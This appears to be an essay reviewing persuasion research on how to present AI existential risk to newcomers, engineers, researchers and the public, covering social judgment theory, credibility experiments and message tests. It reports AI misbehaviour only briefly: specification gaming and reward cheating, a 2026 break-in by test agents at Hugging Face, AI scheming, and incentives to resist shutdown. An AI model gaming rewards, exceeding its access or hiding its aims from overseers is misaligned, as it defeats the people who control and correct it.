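Summaries of social judgment theory differ on where to aim a message. According to McGraw Hill's *Theory Abstracts*, attitudes change more the further a message is from the listener's own view, provided it stays within the latitude of acceptance. *Social Judgment Theory Based Model On Opinion Formation, Polarization And Evolution* (2013) places the most effective message near the boundary between acceptance and noncommitment. These recommendations are similar but could lead a speaker to choose different claims. Neither favours a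 claim the listener already agrees with. An encyclopedia entry, *Social Judgment Theory*, adds that even successful messages should be expected to change attitudes only slightly.

The theory also predicts that people who care more about an issue will reject more positions. *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, by Sherif, Kelly and colleagues, reports five studies which found that people with the same opinion could differ in how involved they were, and that the more involved made coarser distinctions when judging beliefs about their own group. If this applies to AI, a committed opponent might not distinguish "AI deserves priority" from "AI will kill us all", so a speaker would gain little by softening her claim. Most newcomers have no such commitment and may tolerate a larger opening claim than an AI enthusiast would, although a newcomer can also have strong feelings about technology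 companies or about people who predict the end of the world.

### A model of the trade-off

A listener has to change her views more to accept a larger claim, and she has more reason to doubt the speaker who makes it. She might judge the speaker as she would a thermometer. She would revise her guess about the weather if it showed two degrees more than she expected, but would decide it was broken if it showed forty degrees in January.

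A simple formula can represent both effects. Let *d* be the discrepancy between the claim and the listener's belief, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. If she accepted the speaker's word completely, she would move by *d*. Instead she gives it a weight that falls steadily from 1, when they agree, to 0, when the discrepancy reaches some limit *k*:

change = *d* × (1 − *d*/*k*), for *d* up to *k*

When *d* is greater than *k*, the listener ignores the speaker and her view doesn't change. A more credible speaker has a higher *k*. The change is largest when *d* is half of *k*, where the listener moves by a quarter of *k*. The table shows the results for a listener who starts at 0.

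| Discrepancy of the claim | Change with a less credible speaker (*k* = 40) | Change with a more credible speaker (*k* = 120) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 16.7 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 40 | 0 | 26.7 |
| 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 80 | 0 | 26.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 16.7 |

The less credible speaker moves the listener most, by 10 points, with a claim 20 points from her current view. The more credible speaker moves her most, by 30 points, with a claim 60 points away. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *k* for a speaker on AI risk.

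In the model, the listener may not move towards the speaker, but she never ends up further away than she began. Some versions of social judgment theory do predict such a reversal, or "boomerang effect", for messages in the latitude of rejection. The 2013 paper on opinion formation includes this effect in its model, but describes it as generally weaker than the pull towards acceptable messages. It also describes the effect as perhaps the most controversial part of the theory, because not every experiment shows it clearly.

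Suppose half of an audience has a *k* of 40, because they distrust the speaker, and the other half has a *k* of 120. Under this crude formula, a claim 30 points away moves the two halves by 7.5 and 22.5 points, for an average of 15. A claim 60 points away doesn't move the first half and moves the second by 30 points, which also averages 15. The averages match only because of the numbers chosen, but a similar choice could arise with a real audience. A campaigner who wanted mild concern from everyone would prefer the smaller claim, while one who hoped to recruit a few committed supporters would prefer the larger.

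The formula also implies that the speaker can gain by following a modest claim with larger ones. If the less credible speaker makes a claim at 20, the listener moves to 10. A second claim at 30 then moves her to 20, and a third at 40 moves her to 30, which is as far as the more credible speaker got in one attempt. If the speaker instead repeats the claim at 20 three times, the listener moves to 10, then 17.5, then 19.8, and she won't go past 20 however often she hears it. This assumes that the listener keeps each change of opinion, that she doesn't become suspicious as the claims grow, and that the speaker can support each new claim.

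Allahverdyan and Galstyan's more elaborate model, in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014), accounts for the listener's uncertainty by representing an opinion as a spread of probabilities over possible answers. The listener first averages her spread with the speaker's, then scales down the probabilities of answers she had thought nearly impossible. If the two spreads hardly overlap, her opinion hardly changes. Allahverdyan and Galstyan place the latitude of noncommitment between two and three standard deviations from the listener's best guess, and in their model a message centred there usually has the most effect. If her best guess is 10, that range is 20 to 25 with a standard deviation of 5, and 40 to 55 with a standard deviation of 15. They concede that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Still, a newcomer who says "I have no idea" may be open to a larger claim than one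 who has the same best guess and is sure of it.

### Poems and hours of sleep

Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, predicted that a credible source can effectively make larger claims. They derived this from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people find it uncomfortable to hold conflicting thoughts. Disagreeing with someone whose judgment they respect is uncomfortable, and more so when the disagreement is large. People can relieve the discomfort by changing their minds. They can also decide that the other person is unreliable, as Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human. Chapter 8* explains, using the example of politicians who call their opponents disingenuous. This is harder when the other person is an acknowledged authority.

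Aronson and his colleagues asked female students to rank passages from obscure modern poems. Each student then read an opinion of a passage she had ranked near the bottom. The opinion was slightly, moderately or much more favourable than her own ranking. Some students thought it came from T. S. Eliot, and others thought it came from a student at a little-known teachers' college. When they thought Eliot had written it, they changed their rankings more as the gap grew. When they thought the teachers' college student had written it, a moderate gap had more effect than a small one, but a large gap had less effect than a moderate one.

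Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko tested a wider range in 1966, with an essay on how much sleep people need. Most readers first thought the answer was about eight hours. Different versions of the essay recommended eight hours, seven, six, and so on down to none. The researchers told half the readers that the author was a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, and the rest that he was the director of a YMCA, a community organisation with no special knowledge of sleep. The YMCA director changed opinions most when he recommended three hours. The laureate changed them most when he recommended one hour, and his influence fell only when he recommended no sleep at all.

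The fall at the end supports the idea of a limit, even for a Nobel laureate. However, the most effective claims were not at all modest. Most people would think three hours of sleep a night absurd, yet it was the YMCA director's most effective recommendation. If we fit the formula above to the two peaks, starting from eight hours, *k* is 10 hours for the YMCA director and 14 for the laureate. So the Nobel Prize raised the limit by about 40%, compared with the threefold difference in the invented example. This is a rough estimate because the peaks come from comparing fairly small groups of readers.

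There are reasons to doubt that a speaker on AI risk could be so bold. The readers had little emotional stake in the physiology of sleep, and they gave their opinions right after reading an essay. Nobody had to defend the conclusion to a sceptical colleague or sleep less. A newcomer who accepts that AI may cause human extinction has to live with a much more disturbing belief. But she probably knows less about superhuman AI than the readers knew about sleep from experience, which might make her easier to persuade.

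*The comparative statics and dynamics of beliefs* (2008), a more recent experiment, partly supported this. It recorded the opinions of 95 people every 77 milliseconds as they considered messages about criminal sentencing and a rise in tuition fees. On sentencing, a larger gap between the message and a person's own opinion produced more change when the source was credible. When the source was not credible, this did not hold across the whole range of gaps. The experiment did not find that credibility changed the effect of the gap in this way on tuition fees.

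### Why a good endorser allows a larger opening claim

If these results are right, a speaker should choose her endorsers and her opening claim together. Someone with no credentials, talking to a friend who has never heard the arguments, may do best with a claim close to what the friend already believes. If she can quote Geoffrey Hinton to a listener who respects him, she can start with a claim further from what the listener believes. Quoting Hinton to establish that chatbots make mistakes would add little, since the listener can check that herself.

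The table may explain why recent experiments that changed the name on a message found so little effect. Tripling *k* adds less than 2 points of change at a discrepancy of 10 points, but more than 26 at a discrepancy of 40. So a famous name might matter more for a claim about human extinction than for the ordinary policies that Gallegos and colleagues used. This is a guess, because the experiments weren't designed to test it, and the laureate's effect on opinions about sleep suggests the difference would be smaller than in the table.

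Quoting an expert is also different from being one. In the poem and sleep experiments, readers thought the eminent person had written the message, whereas a newcomer who hears about Hinton from a friend has to trust the friend to report him accurately. As with signed statements, the endorser must also have made the claim in question, not just a milder one.

### An experiment without a limit

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2014), in *Is there negative social influence?*, found no sign that large disagreements reduce persuasion. In their study, 89 sociology students in Groningen gave their opinions on a range of issues on a scale from 0 to 100, then saw one other person's opinion on an issue and gave their own again. Across 617 such cases, the further apart the two opinions had been, the more the student moved towards the other person, in a nearly linear relationship. The published estimates imply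 a shift of about 2 points when the opinions were 20 points apart and about 13 when they were 60 apart.

Some of this may be an artefact, because people who answer the same question twice rarely give the same number. A student whose first answer was unusually extreme for her would start far from most other people and probably give a second answer closer to her usual view, which would look like persuasion. The experimenters also chose issues that had no factual answer, and the students saw only a number, without an argument or a named source. So the result doesn't show how people respond to a startling claim about the world, where disagreement can be evidence that the speaker is wrong.

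The evidence against reversal is stronger. In a second experiment, with 100 students in the analysis, Takács and colleagues gave some students reason to dislike their partner, such as being cheated in a game or sent an unfriendly message, before showing them the partner's opinion. After students first saw that opinion, 8.7% of opinions in this treatment moved away from it, compared with 7.4% without the manipulation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The movements away also began from smaller disagreements, averaging 17 points in this treatment, compared with 38 points for movements closer. A speaker whose strong claim fails may therefore have wasted an opportunity without making the listener more hostile to the idea, although she may still have damaged her reputation.

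### Small request first, or large request first

The modest-claim tactic starts with a small claim and leaves larger ones for later. Campaigners sometimes defend this order by citing the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser demonstrated the effect in 1966. In their first experiment, a caller asked Californian housewives a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later he asked if five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards and classifying their household products. About 53% of those who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received only the larger request. In the second experiment, 76% of residents who had accepted a small sign about safe driving agreed to have a huge, ugly one in their front garden, compared with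 17% of people who had received no earlier request.

More surprisingly, almost half of those who had signed a petition about keeping California beautiful also agreed to the safe-driving sign. The two subjects are unrelated, so these people can't have been following an argument from one claim to the next. Freedman and Fraser thought that agreeing to the first request had led people to see themselves as the kind of person who helps with good causes. *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity* (1976) likewise reports that it made no difference whether the two requests concerned the same issue. When they did, a persuasive message and a small request had a cumulative effect, so the request seems to have done something the message did not.

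Later research found a smaller effect than the original experiments did. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the experiments in 1983, the average effect was small, and nearly half of the studies had found no effect or the opposite one. Jerry Burger's 1999 review found that the technique could help or hurt depending on how people used it. According to Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology*, the technique fails when the same person makes both requests. This matters because someone who explains AI risk to a friend usually makes both the modest claim and the strong one, often within a few minutes.

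There is also evidence for starting with the larger request. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to work without pay as counsellors to young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. Everyone refused. The experimenters then asked whether they would take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, and half said yes. When the zoo trip was the only request, just 17% agreed. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face effect. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the study in Germany and reported in 2021 that they had found the effect again.

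Both results are about agreeing to requests, not accepting beliefs, so a speaker can't simply use them to justify whichever approach she already prefers. Cialdini explained his result by reciprocity, with the students feeling that they should give something up because the requester had. To test this, he had the experimenters describe both tasks to a third group and then ask only for the zoo trip, and 25% agreed. If the trip had merely seemed small next to two years of counselling, this group should have agreed about as often as those who had refused the larger request. A speaker who retreats from "AI will kill everyone" to "AI deserves priority" hasn't done the listener a favour. The listener may conclude that she exaggerated the first time, and if she never believed the stronger claim, she was dishonest. Whether one group's extreme claims help a more moderate group is a separate question,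 about what social scientists call the radical-flank effect.

The foot-in-the-door effect carries over somewhat better, though mainly to requests for action. Macmillan's *Effects of Others’ Requests* notes that it works especially well for political causes and charities, where people who have signed a petition become more willing to make a larger contribution. A campaigner could therefore reasonably ask a concerned listener to email her representative before asking her to volunteer every weekend. Agreeing that chatbots make mistakes, by contrast, takes no effort and gives the listener no evidence about what kind of person she is, so there is little reason to expect it to make her more willing to accept that AI could cause a catastrophe.

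A sequence of claims can still work as an argument. If a listener has accepted two premises and the conclusion follows from them, she has a good reason to accept the conclusion that doesn't depend on who the speaker is. If the conclusion doesn't follow, the speaker is relying on her wish to seem consistent, and she can avoid the conclusion by taking back one of the premises.

The order of the claims may also affect what a listener remembers. Allahverdyan and Galstyan review experiments in which people heard two opposing messages. The second usually had more influence if the experimenters measured opinions soon afterwards, while the first had more influence after a long delay. The claims in an introduction to AI risk don't oppose each other, so these results are only suggestive. But a listener who is thinking about extinction when the conversation ends may, a month later, mainly remember that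 her friend was worried about chatbots.

### Rationing unusual opinions

In the experiments above, speakers start with a given level of credibility. In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander described how a person can gain and lose it within a group. A member gains what he called idiosyncrasy credit by being competent and meeting the group's expectations, and loses it by departing from those expectations. If she runs out, the group stops listening to her or excludes her.

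Hollander tested part of the idea in 1960 with groups of engineering students who worked on a series of problems together. One member of each group secretly worked for the experimenter and usually had the right answer. In some groups he broke the agreed rules of discussion from the start, and in others only after following them for a while. The groups accepted his suggestions more readily when he had conformed first. This supports starting with what a group finds acceptable, although the experiment was more about how he behaved than what opinions he held.

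The popular form of the idea comes from a 2014 forum post by Peter Wildeford (then Peter Hurford), "You have a set amount of 'weirdness points'. Spend them wisely." He argued that people tolerate only so much strangeness from one person, so someone promoting an unusual cause should be conventional in other ways. On this view, a speaker who hopes to persuade her colleagues about AI risk might dress as they do and not bring up her plans to have her brain frozen until another time.

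This could equally be a reason to state one's view of AI risk in full, although people often take it as advice to tone that view down. If AI risk is the speaker's most important unusual opinion, she might keep quiet about all the others so that she can state this one in full. The number of points an opinion uses up also depends on what the group already thinks. In the autumn of 2026, most Americans told pollsters that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, so a speaker after that probably needed fewer points to raise the subject than Wildeford's readers did in 2014.

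A fixed budget also leaves out half of Hollander's theory, which is that people can earn more credit. The man in the engineering groups became more influential during the session because the others saw that he kept being right. A speaker on AI risk could similarly make a modest prediction that her listener can check, such as that the next generation of AI systems will show a particular fault. If the fault appears, her listener has more reason to hear her out about what might come later. If it doesn't, she should expect to lose some credit and perhaps be less sure of the rest of her argument.

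## Starting from present-day failures with engineers and researchers

People who build software for a living have all seen it fail, so they usually accept the first claim on the ladder quickly. They also know enough to follow an argument for the second claim and to notice if it is bad. In 2022, two people who often talked to such audiences wrote down what they did and how listeners reacted.

### Letting engineers extrapolate

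Aryeh Englander wrote in *On presenting the case for AI risk* (2022) that he was puzzled that other people had such trouble getting anyone to take AI risk seriously, since he could hardly remember meeting resistance. He worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and mostly talked to engineers who were developing AI for the military, space exploration and public health.

Englander opened with problems in systems that already existed. One was specification gaming, in which a system achieves the goal its designers wrote down but not the one they had in mind. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained an agent to score points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. He also covered harmful side effects, systems that break in unfamiliar conditions, the difficulty of testing them, and competition that leads everyone to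 cut corners. He added only at the end that the same problems could be catastrophic if AI became much more powerful.

He told his listeners that current failures come partly from the complexity of the systems and of the settings where people use them, and partly from the tendency of powerful optimisers to find solutions nobody foresaw. Engineers who accept this can work out for themselves what happens as systems and settings become more complex and optimisers become more powerful, and his listeners often did so before he explained it.

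Englander then raised reasons not to worry, such as that nobody would be stupid enough to deploy a very powerful system without safeguards. Listeners usually rejected these on their own, some saying they had seen that film and it hadn't ended well. The elaboration likelihood model would predict fairly durable beliefs, because the listeners were producing the arguments themselves.

A reader of Englander's post suggested a harder objection, which is that we'd expect failures like these from a young field, and engineers could fix them long before they killed everyone. This challenges the step from the first claim on the ladder to the second. The reader thought a speaker would then have to talk about systems with goals of their own, and give reasons to expect we won't manage to correct them. Englander replied that he deliberately brings up such points too, and that by then he has shown he isn't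 a crank. In Hollander's terms, he has earned some credit, so people will listen to his answer, but he still needs to have one.

Englander called his evidence anecdotal and not fully thought through. His main aim was to get engineers to do more about the safety of today's AI, and he suspected that promoting research on existential risk would have been much harder. His listeners had a practical reason to agree with him, because they knew their customers would refuse to deploy an unreliable system. He thought researchers at a commercial start-up might be less receptive. The only real resistance he remembered came when he led with long-term concerns, or when a listener had already heard the arguments and dismissed them as science fiction.

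### Explaining without trying to convince

Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, had between 100 and 200 conversations with academics, depending on how they are counted, mostly with other doctoral students. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) advises opening with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to understand what happens inside a neural network. He found it easier to leave out extinction unless someone asked. In one version of his pitch, he asked people to consider how good GPT-3 was, how fast such models were improving and where they might be in ten years. He then asked what could go wrong if nobody understood or controlled them. This was usually enough to convince people that someone should work on the problem.

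When Hobbhahn opened with extinction, people tended to suspect that he wanted attention or wasn't doing serious research. He sympathised, since he is sceptical himself of claims that nuclear power plants or fertiliser will end civilisation, mostly because he can't think of a detailed mechanism. Tyler Harris had noticed the same obstacle when reading *The Precipice*. A speaker can avoid this obstacle by not mentioning extinction or by supplying the mechanism. Hobbhahn reports that detailed accounts of how current AI methods could go wrong usually worked well.

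He also recommends sending people papers, because doctoral students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously. Even an unreviewed preprint would do. Taking a preprint more seriously than a blog post looks like the kind of shortcut described earlier, since the preprint may not have been checked any more carefully. It could also be reasonable, because someone who writes in the form of a paper probably knows the field's conventions and some of its literature.

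Hobbhahn's other main recommendation is to explain without trying to convince. Trying to persuade people had made him less willing to take criticism seriously, because he assumed he was right. It can also make listeners feel as if Jehovah's Witnesses are at the door. So he began to explain why some people think AI safety matters, and let listeners draw their own conclusions. If they were interested, he showed them how their own research could lead into the field. For example, someone who trained systems by rewarding them could study how to design the rewards.

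He too states some limits. The most senior people were the most dismissive, but he had talked to only a handful of professors. The conversations had become easier over the years, and he couldn't tell how much of this came from better AI, a better pitch, his seniority or lower standards. When a reader asked whether he had convinced people that the existential risk was more than negligible, he said probably not in a first conversation, though several had found it more plausible over time. Some listeners wanted to relabel their existing research as safety work, as he admits he had done himself, and few changed what they worked on.

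The same advice may not suit academics in other fields. One commenter had talked to 30 to 50 faculty members and worked mostly with behavioural and biological scientists. He found that conservative ones were often quite responsive to arguments about extinction. He also found science-fiction films useful for introducing the subject, once he knew which ones his listener liked.

Both men were judging their own conversations, and neither systematically compared his opening with another. A listener who doesn't object may just be polite. Both men also spoke to their listeners as technical colleagues, which may explain some of their success.

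### What researchers liked reading

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports ratings from about 28 machine-learning researchers, chosen at random from authors at three leading conferences. The researchers read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table shows the combined ranking.

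| Rank | Introduction | Author's work at the time | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, essays on how AI changes as it grows | Machine-learning professor | 2 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, talk on what AI researchers think | Interviewer of AI researchers | 6 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, essay for language-processing researchers | Professor of language processing | 1 |
| 4 | John Schulman, answers to frequent arguments | Co-founder of OpenAI | 7 |
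| 5 | Stuart Russell, short essay on common myths | Computer science professor | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, talk on current research | AI safety researcher | 5 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, essay on why alignment could be hard | Analyst at a grant-maker | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | Philosopher at the same grant-maker | 3 |

In their comments, researchers repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and wanted empirical evidence. They disliked speculation, philosophical approaches and an emphasis on extinction or fear.

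These complaints support Hobbhahn's advice, and the ranking seems to as well, because the two least popular introductions may also be the most direct about existential risk, as a commenter pointed out. But the researchers could see who had written each one. Cotra and Carlsmith weren't machine-learning researchers, and their pieces also differed from Steinhardt's in length, style and subject. Readers might have disliked the strong claims, the outsiders who made them, or neither. Gates later commented that an author's standing in the field seemed important, but acknowledged that the survey hadn't tested this. Gates's own talk came second without that advantage, although it was mostly about the opinions of AI researchers. Participants may also have rated it more favorably because Gates ran the survey and they were still waiting to be paid.

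Everyone went through the material in the same order, which may also have affected the ratings. Tiredness can't explain the ranking, because the last two introductions did fairly well. But Carlsmith's talk came straight after Steinhardt's essays, the most popular of all, and may have suffered by comparison. Some of the gaps are also small. When people rated how much they liked the material, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, and a commenter calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. The calculation is only approximate because it treats the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people.

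A better experiment would use four versions of one essay, each with either a professor's name or an unknown one and either a modest or a strong conclusion. Given how much the ratings in the pilot varied, about 150 researchers would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect of the name, and the same sample would be enough to test the effect of the conclusion.

That experiment should also measure belief before and after, which the pilot did not. Popularity is a poor measure of persuasion, and agreement may be a worse one, because an essay that repeats what the reader already thinks will score high on agreement without changing her mind. So Carlsmith's talk could have changed people's minds more than Steinhardt's essays did. Hobbhahn had found Cotra's arguments useful in conversation, even though her essay came second to last in the pilot.

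### Long interviews and short readings

Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Ninety-two had submitted papers to leading conferences, and the other five were recommended. The interviewees in the first 11 published conversations had answered an unsolicited email and been paid, according to Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*.

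Gates opened with the researcher's own work and her hopes and worries about AI, not with current failures. Gates next asked when AI might be able to do every human job, and then had her imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Gates pointed out that translating such wishes into mathematics is hard, and might still be hard in the future. Gates then asked her to judge two claims: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to prevent people from switching them off. Both claims ended with the words "and this is dangerous", which puts them well above the bottom of the ladder.

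Of the 95 researchers who responded to the first claim, 55 called it valid at some point in the interview and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both. Some critics thought engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of development or catch it in testing. Englander's reader had raised the same objection.

When Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later, 82 of 86 replied, and 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. If that is a share of the 82, it comes to about 42 people, or 43% of the original 97. This is encouraging for a single conversation, but the researchers were answering the person who had interviewed them, and a "lasting effect" needn't mean a large change or even more concern. There was also no comparison group, so some might have changed their minds anyway.

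A speaker could still end a conversation with a question from the interviews, and the answer might show whether the conversation had an effect. Gates asked 58 of the researchers if they had changed their mind about anything while talking, and 24 said yes. That share is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated. But those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49), whereas the researchers' earlier opinions about AI predicted very little.

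The interviews also cast some doubt on Hobbhahn's impression of senior academics. On average, the researchers who accepted both of Gates's claims had a higher h-index than those who rejected them. The h-index measures how much a scientist publishes and how often others cite that work. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more sympathetic.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested written arguments with a stronger design. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 responded. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings: an excerpt from Russell on the problem of giving AI the right goals, an older warning by computer scientist Bill Joy that dealt mainly with other technologies, a vivid account of the near future by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* news story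 that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, respondents rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and no reading was clearly more effective than the others. Respondents found Russell's the most convincing, which fits the pilot's finding that researchers like to hear from other researchers. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text if they were evenly divided. With groups that small, Field could reliably detect only differences between readings of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which would be a remarkable effect for a few minutes of reading. The survey is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but little evidence either way about a modest one.

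Field's results don't necessarily conflict with Gates's. In an hour of conversation, a researcher can raise her own objection and get an answer, which a short text can't offer. She may also sincerely report that an interview influenced her even if her view moved by less than a point on a five-point scale.

Some of Field's respondents objected that the material they read extrapolated naively from a trend, and one wrote that nobody with a scientific brain would do that. Englander's engineers also extrapolated, from present failures to catastrophic ones, but they did it themselves. This might be a reason to present the failures and then ask listeners what they expect to happen next, but it is only a suggestion, because the two audiences differed in so many other ways.

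Field's explanation for the scepticism, that many researchers don't know ideas such as instrumental convergence, may be weaker than his summary suggests. He counts 21% as having heard of that idea, but his detailed results show that these respondents knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Familiarity with the idea correlated at −0.23 with thinking that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Some of this weak correlation may come from the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms and worry about the risks because of their profession. Teaching researchers the terms might therefore have little effect on how concerned they are.

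### How researchers had changed by 2026

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that held introductory calls with 311 machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, when it was about to close for lack of money. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average. Staff introduced existential and catastrophic risks directly, then discussed research that matched the person's expertise. Only 52% gave feedback immediately afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone called. Only 2.3% of those who received Arkose's emails responded, so the people on the calls were already unusually interested. Still, naming the most serious risks did not put this group off, although Hobbhahn's experience suggested it might.

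Researchers at AI companies may hardly count as newcomers any more. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Twenty of the 25 called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All those at leading AI companies said that they regularly discussed such possibilities at work and that their leaders encouraged it.

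Academics were more sceptical, and some described pressure to be so. One said that people who raise these ideas risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor called scepticism part of academic culture. Hobbhahn thought that older academics distrust bold claims because they have seen AI fall short of its promises many times. A company researcher instead remembered a series of arguments about what AI couldn't do that had turned out to be false. A speaker who extrapolates from present systems should therefore expect more resistance in a university than in a company, even from people with the same technical knowledge.

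These interviews are not a representative survey of opinion, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and Field and colleagues recruited many of them because they had written about self-improving AI or been recommended by someone. The interviews also took place before the events of 2026, and there are few published accounts of how researchers have responded since then. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that, of the ten self-described experts surveyed at a Harvard talk in March 2026, two lowered their estimate of the risk and none raised it, though Nate Soares was the speaker.

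Young researchers seem to have changed the fastest. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from around the end of 2025, reports that applications to MATS, an AI safety training programme, had grown about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, called safety research a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. She also said academics had long regarded the people behind it as they would religious recruiters, which is very close to what Hobbhahn wanted to avoid. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate academics' distrust.

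Hobbhahn's advice about papers has also become easier to follow. In September 2026, a speaker could send a colleague *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Barto (who won a Turing Award for his work on learning from rewards) and scientists at OpenAI and Microsoft. A researcher who ignores blog posts might read the paper, though its authors may disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is.

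### Opening with an incident from 2026

Englander had to build his talks around failures that were mostly harmless or confined to experiments. A speaker can now open with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The claim is still modest because it describes something that has happened, but the event is much closer to what the speaker fears.

The contrast with 2022 is some evidence for the second claim on the ladder, that failures grow more serious as systems grow more capable. An engineer could reply that companies had also given their systems much more access to other computers, and that any program can do more damage with more access. Both points are probably true, so the speaker can accept them and ask whether the engineer expects companies to give future systems less access.

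She should be ready for an engineer to ask what instructions the agents in the incident had, how the test environment was supposed to contain them, and whether someone had configured it badly. Attacking the wrong computer when told to attack computers is a more ordinary fault than attacking one when nobody wanted an attack. If she can't say which parts of the failure the agents caused and which the staff caused, the engineer may reasonably conclude that the company needs better security. Soares had a similar worry about how people would read the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

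Some researchers also think the AI safety community reads too much into strange behaviour. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides what it is trying to do, with studies from about fifty years earlier that overstated the language abilities of apes. The paper treats the risk as serious but calls for more rigorous evidence of it. With a listener who shares this view, a speaker would do better to describe what the agents did without saying what they wanted.

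For some engineers, a dramatic incident may be a worse opening than a dull one, because they can't reproduce it and much of what they know about it comes from a company whose motives they may distrust. But in an afternoon they can train a small agent on a badly chosen reward and watch it cheat. A speaker with enough time could use both, starting with the failure the listener can check, then asking what would have to be different for the same fault to lead to a break-in. No published study seems to have compared the two openings or tested how researchers respond to the 2026 incidents.

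## Tests of modest and strong messages on the public

Most people can't check an argument about AI by training an agent and watching it cheat, so campaigners have tried to find out which messages persuade people who have to judge from what they are told. The results of two of their tests seem to conflict. In an October 2025 survey, Americans found messages about existential risk less compelling than messages about jobs or children. But after an hour-long discussion at Harvard about whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, many in the audience thought this was more likely than they had before.

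### Which slogans people prefer

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would make Americans most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and the others work for a campaign agency and a think tank. The team surveyed 1,063 people online on October 20 and 21, 2025, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 election.

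Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four short messages and chose the most and least compelling. The messages were drawn at random from a set of 18, with three on each of six themes. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents respondents from rating everything highly.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and respondents picked them as least persuasive less often than messages about inequality, mental health or existential risk. Existential risk had the lowest score overall. It came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the study's summary describes it as the lowest-performing theme across all demographics.

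The test also bears on endorsements. For jobs and children, messages that described a concrete risk did better than appeals to consensus or social proof. But each theme had only three messages, so each tactic within it was represented by only one or two sentences, and a single clumsy one could make a tactic look bad. One message sharply lowered the average for the mental health theme: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have scored about zero. Slogans are also too short to explain who the experts are or why they would know.

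The scores measure how messages compare with each other, not how well any of them works. The simplest version of the method scores a message by subtracting the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then dividing by the number of times they saw it. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the scores of all 18 messages must average zero. Suppose a jobs message would persuade 12% of readers to sign a petition and an extinction message 11%. The jobs message should win, as it should if the figures were 2% and 1%, or 62% and 61%. A campaigner would want to know which of these was true, but can't find out from the scores.

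People may have favoured messages they already agreed with, as researchers may have when they rated introductions. In the discrepancy model, such messages would change their opinions very little. People may also be wrong about what would make them act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This gives some reason to doubt that the jobs theme would move people to political action, even though it did best in a test of what would make people sign petitions.

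The themes differ in subject as well as strength. An AI system that replaces an accountant may be doing exactly what its makers intended, so the jobs message isn't a weaker version of the extinction claim. The survey is good evidence about which topics attract Americans when presented in a single sentence, but it doesn't show whether a speaker who begins with jobs can later persuade the same listener about extinction.

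### A strong claim and a receptive audience

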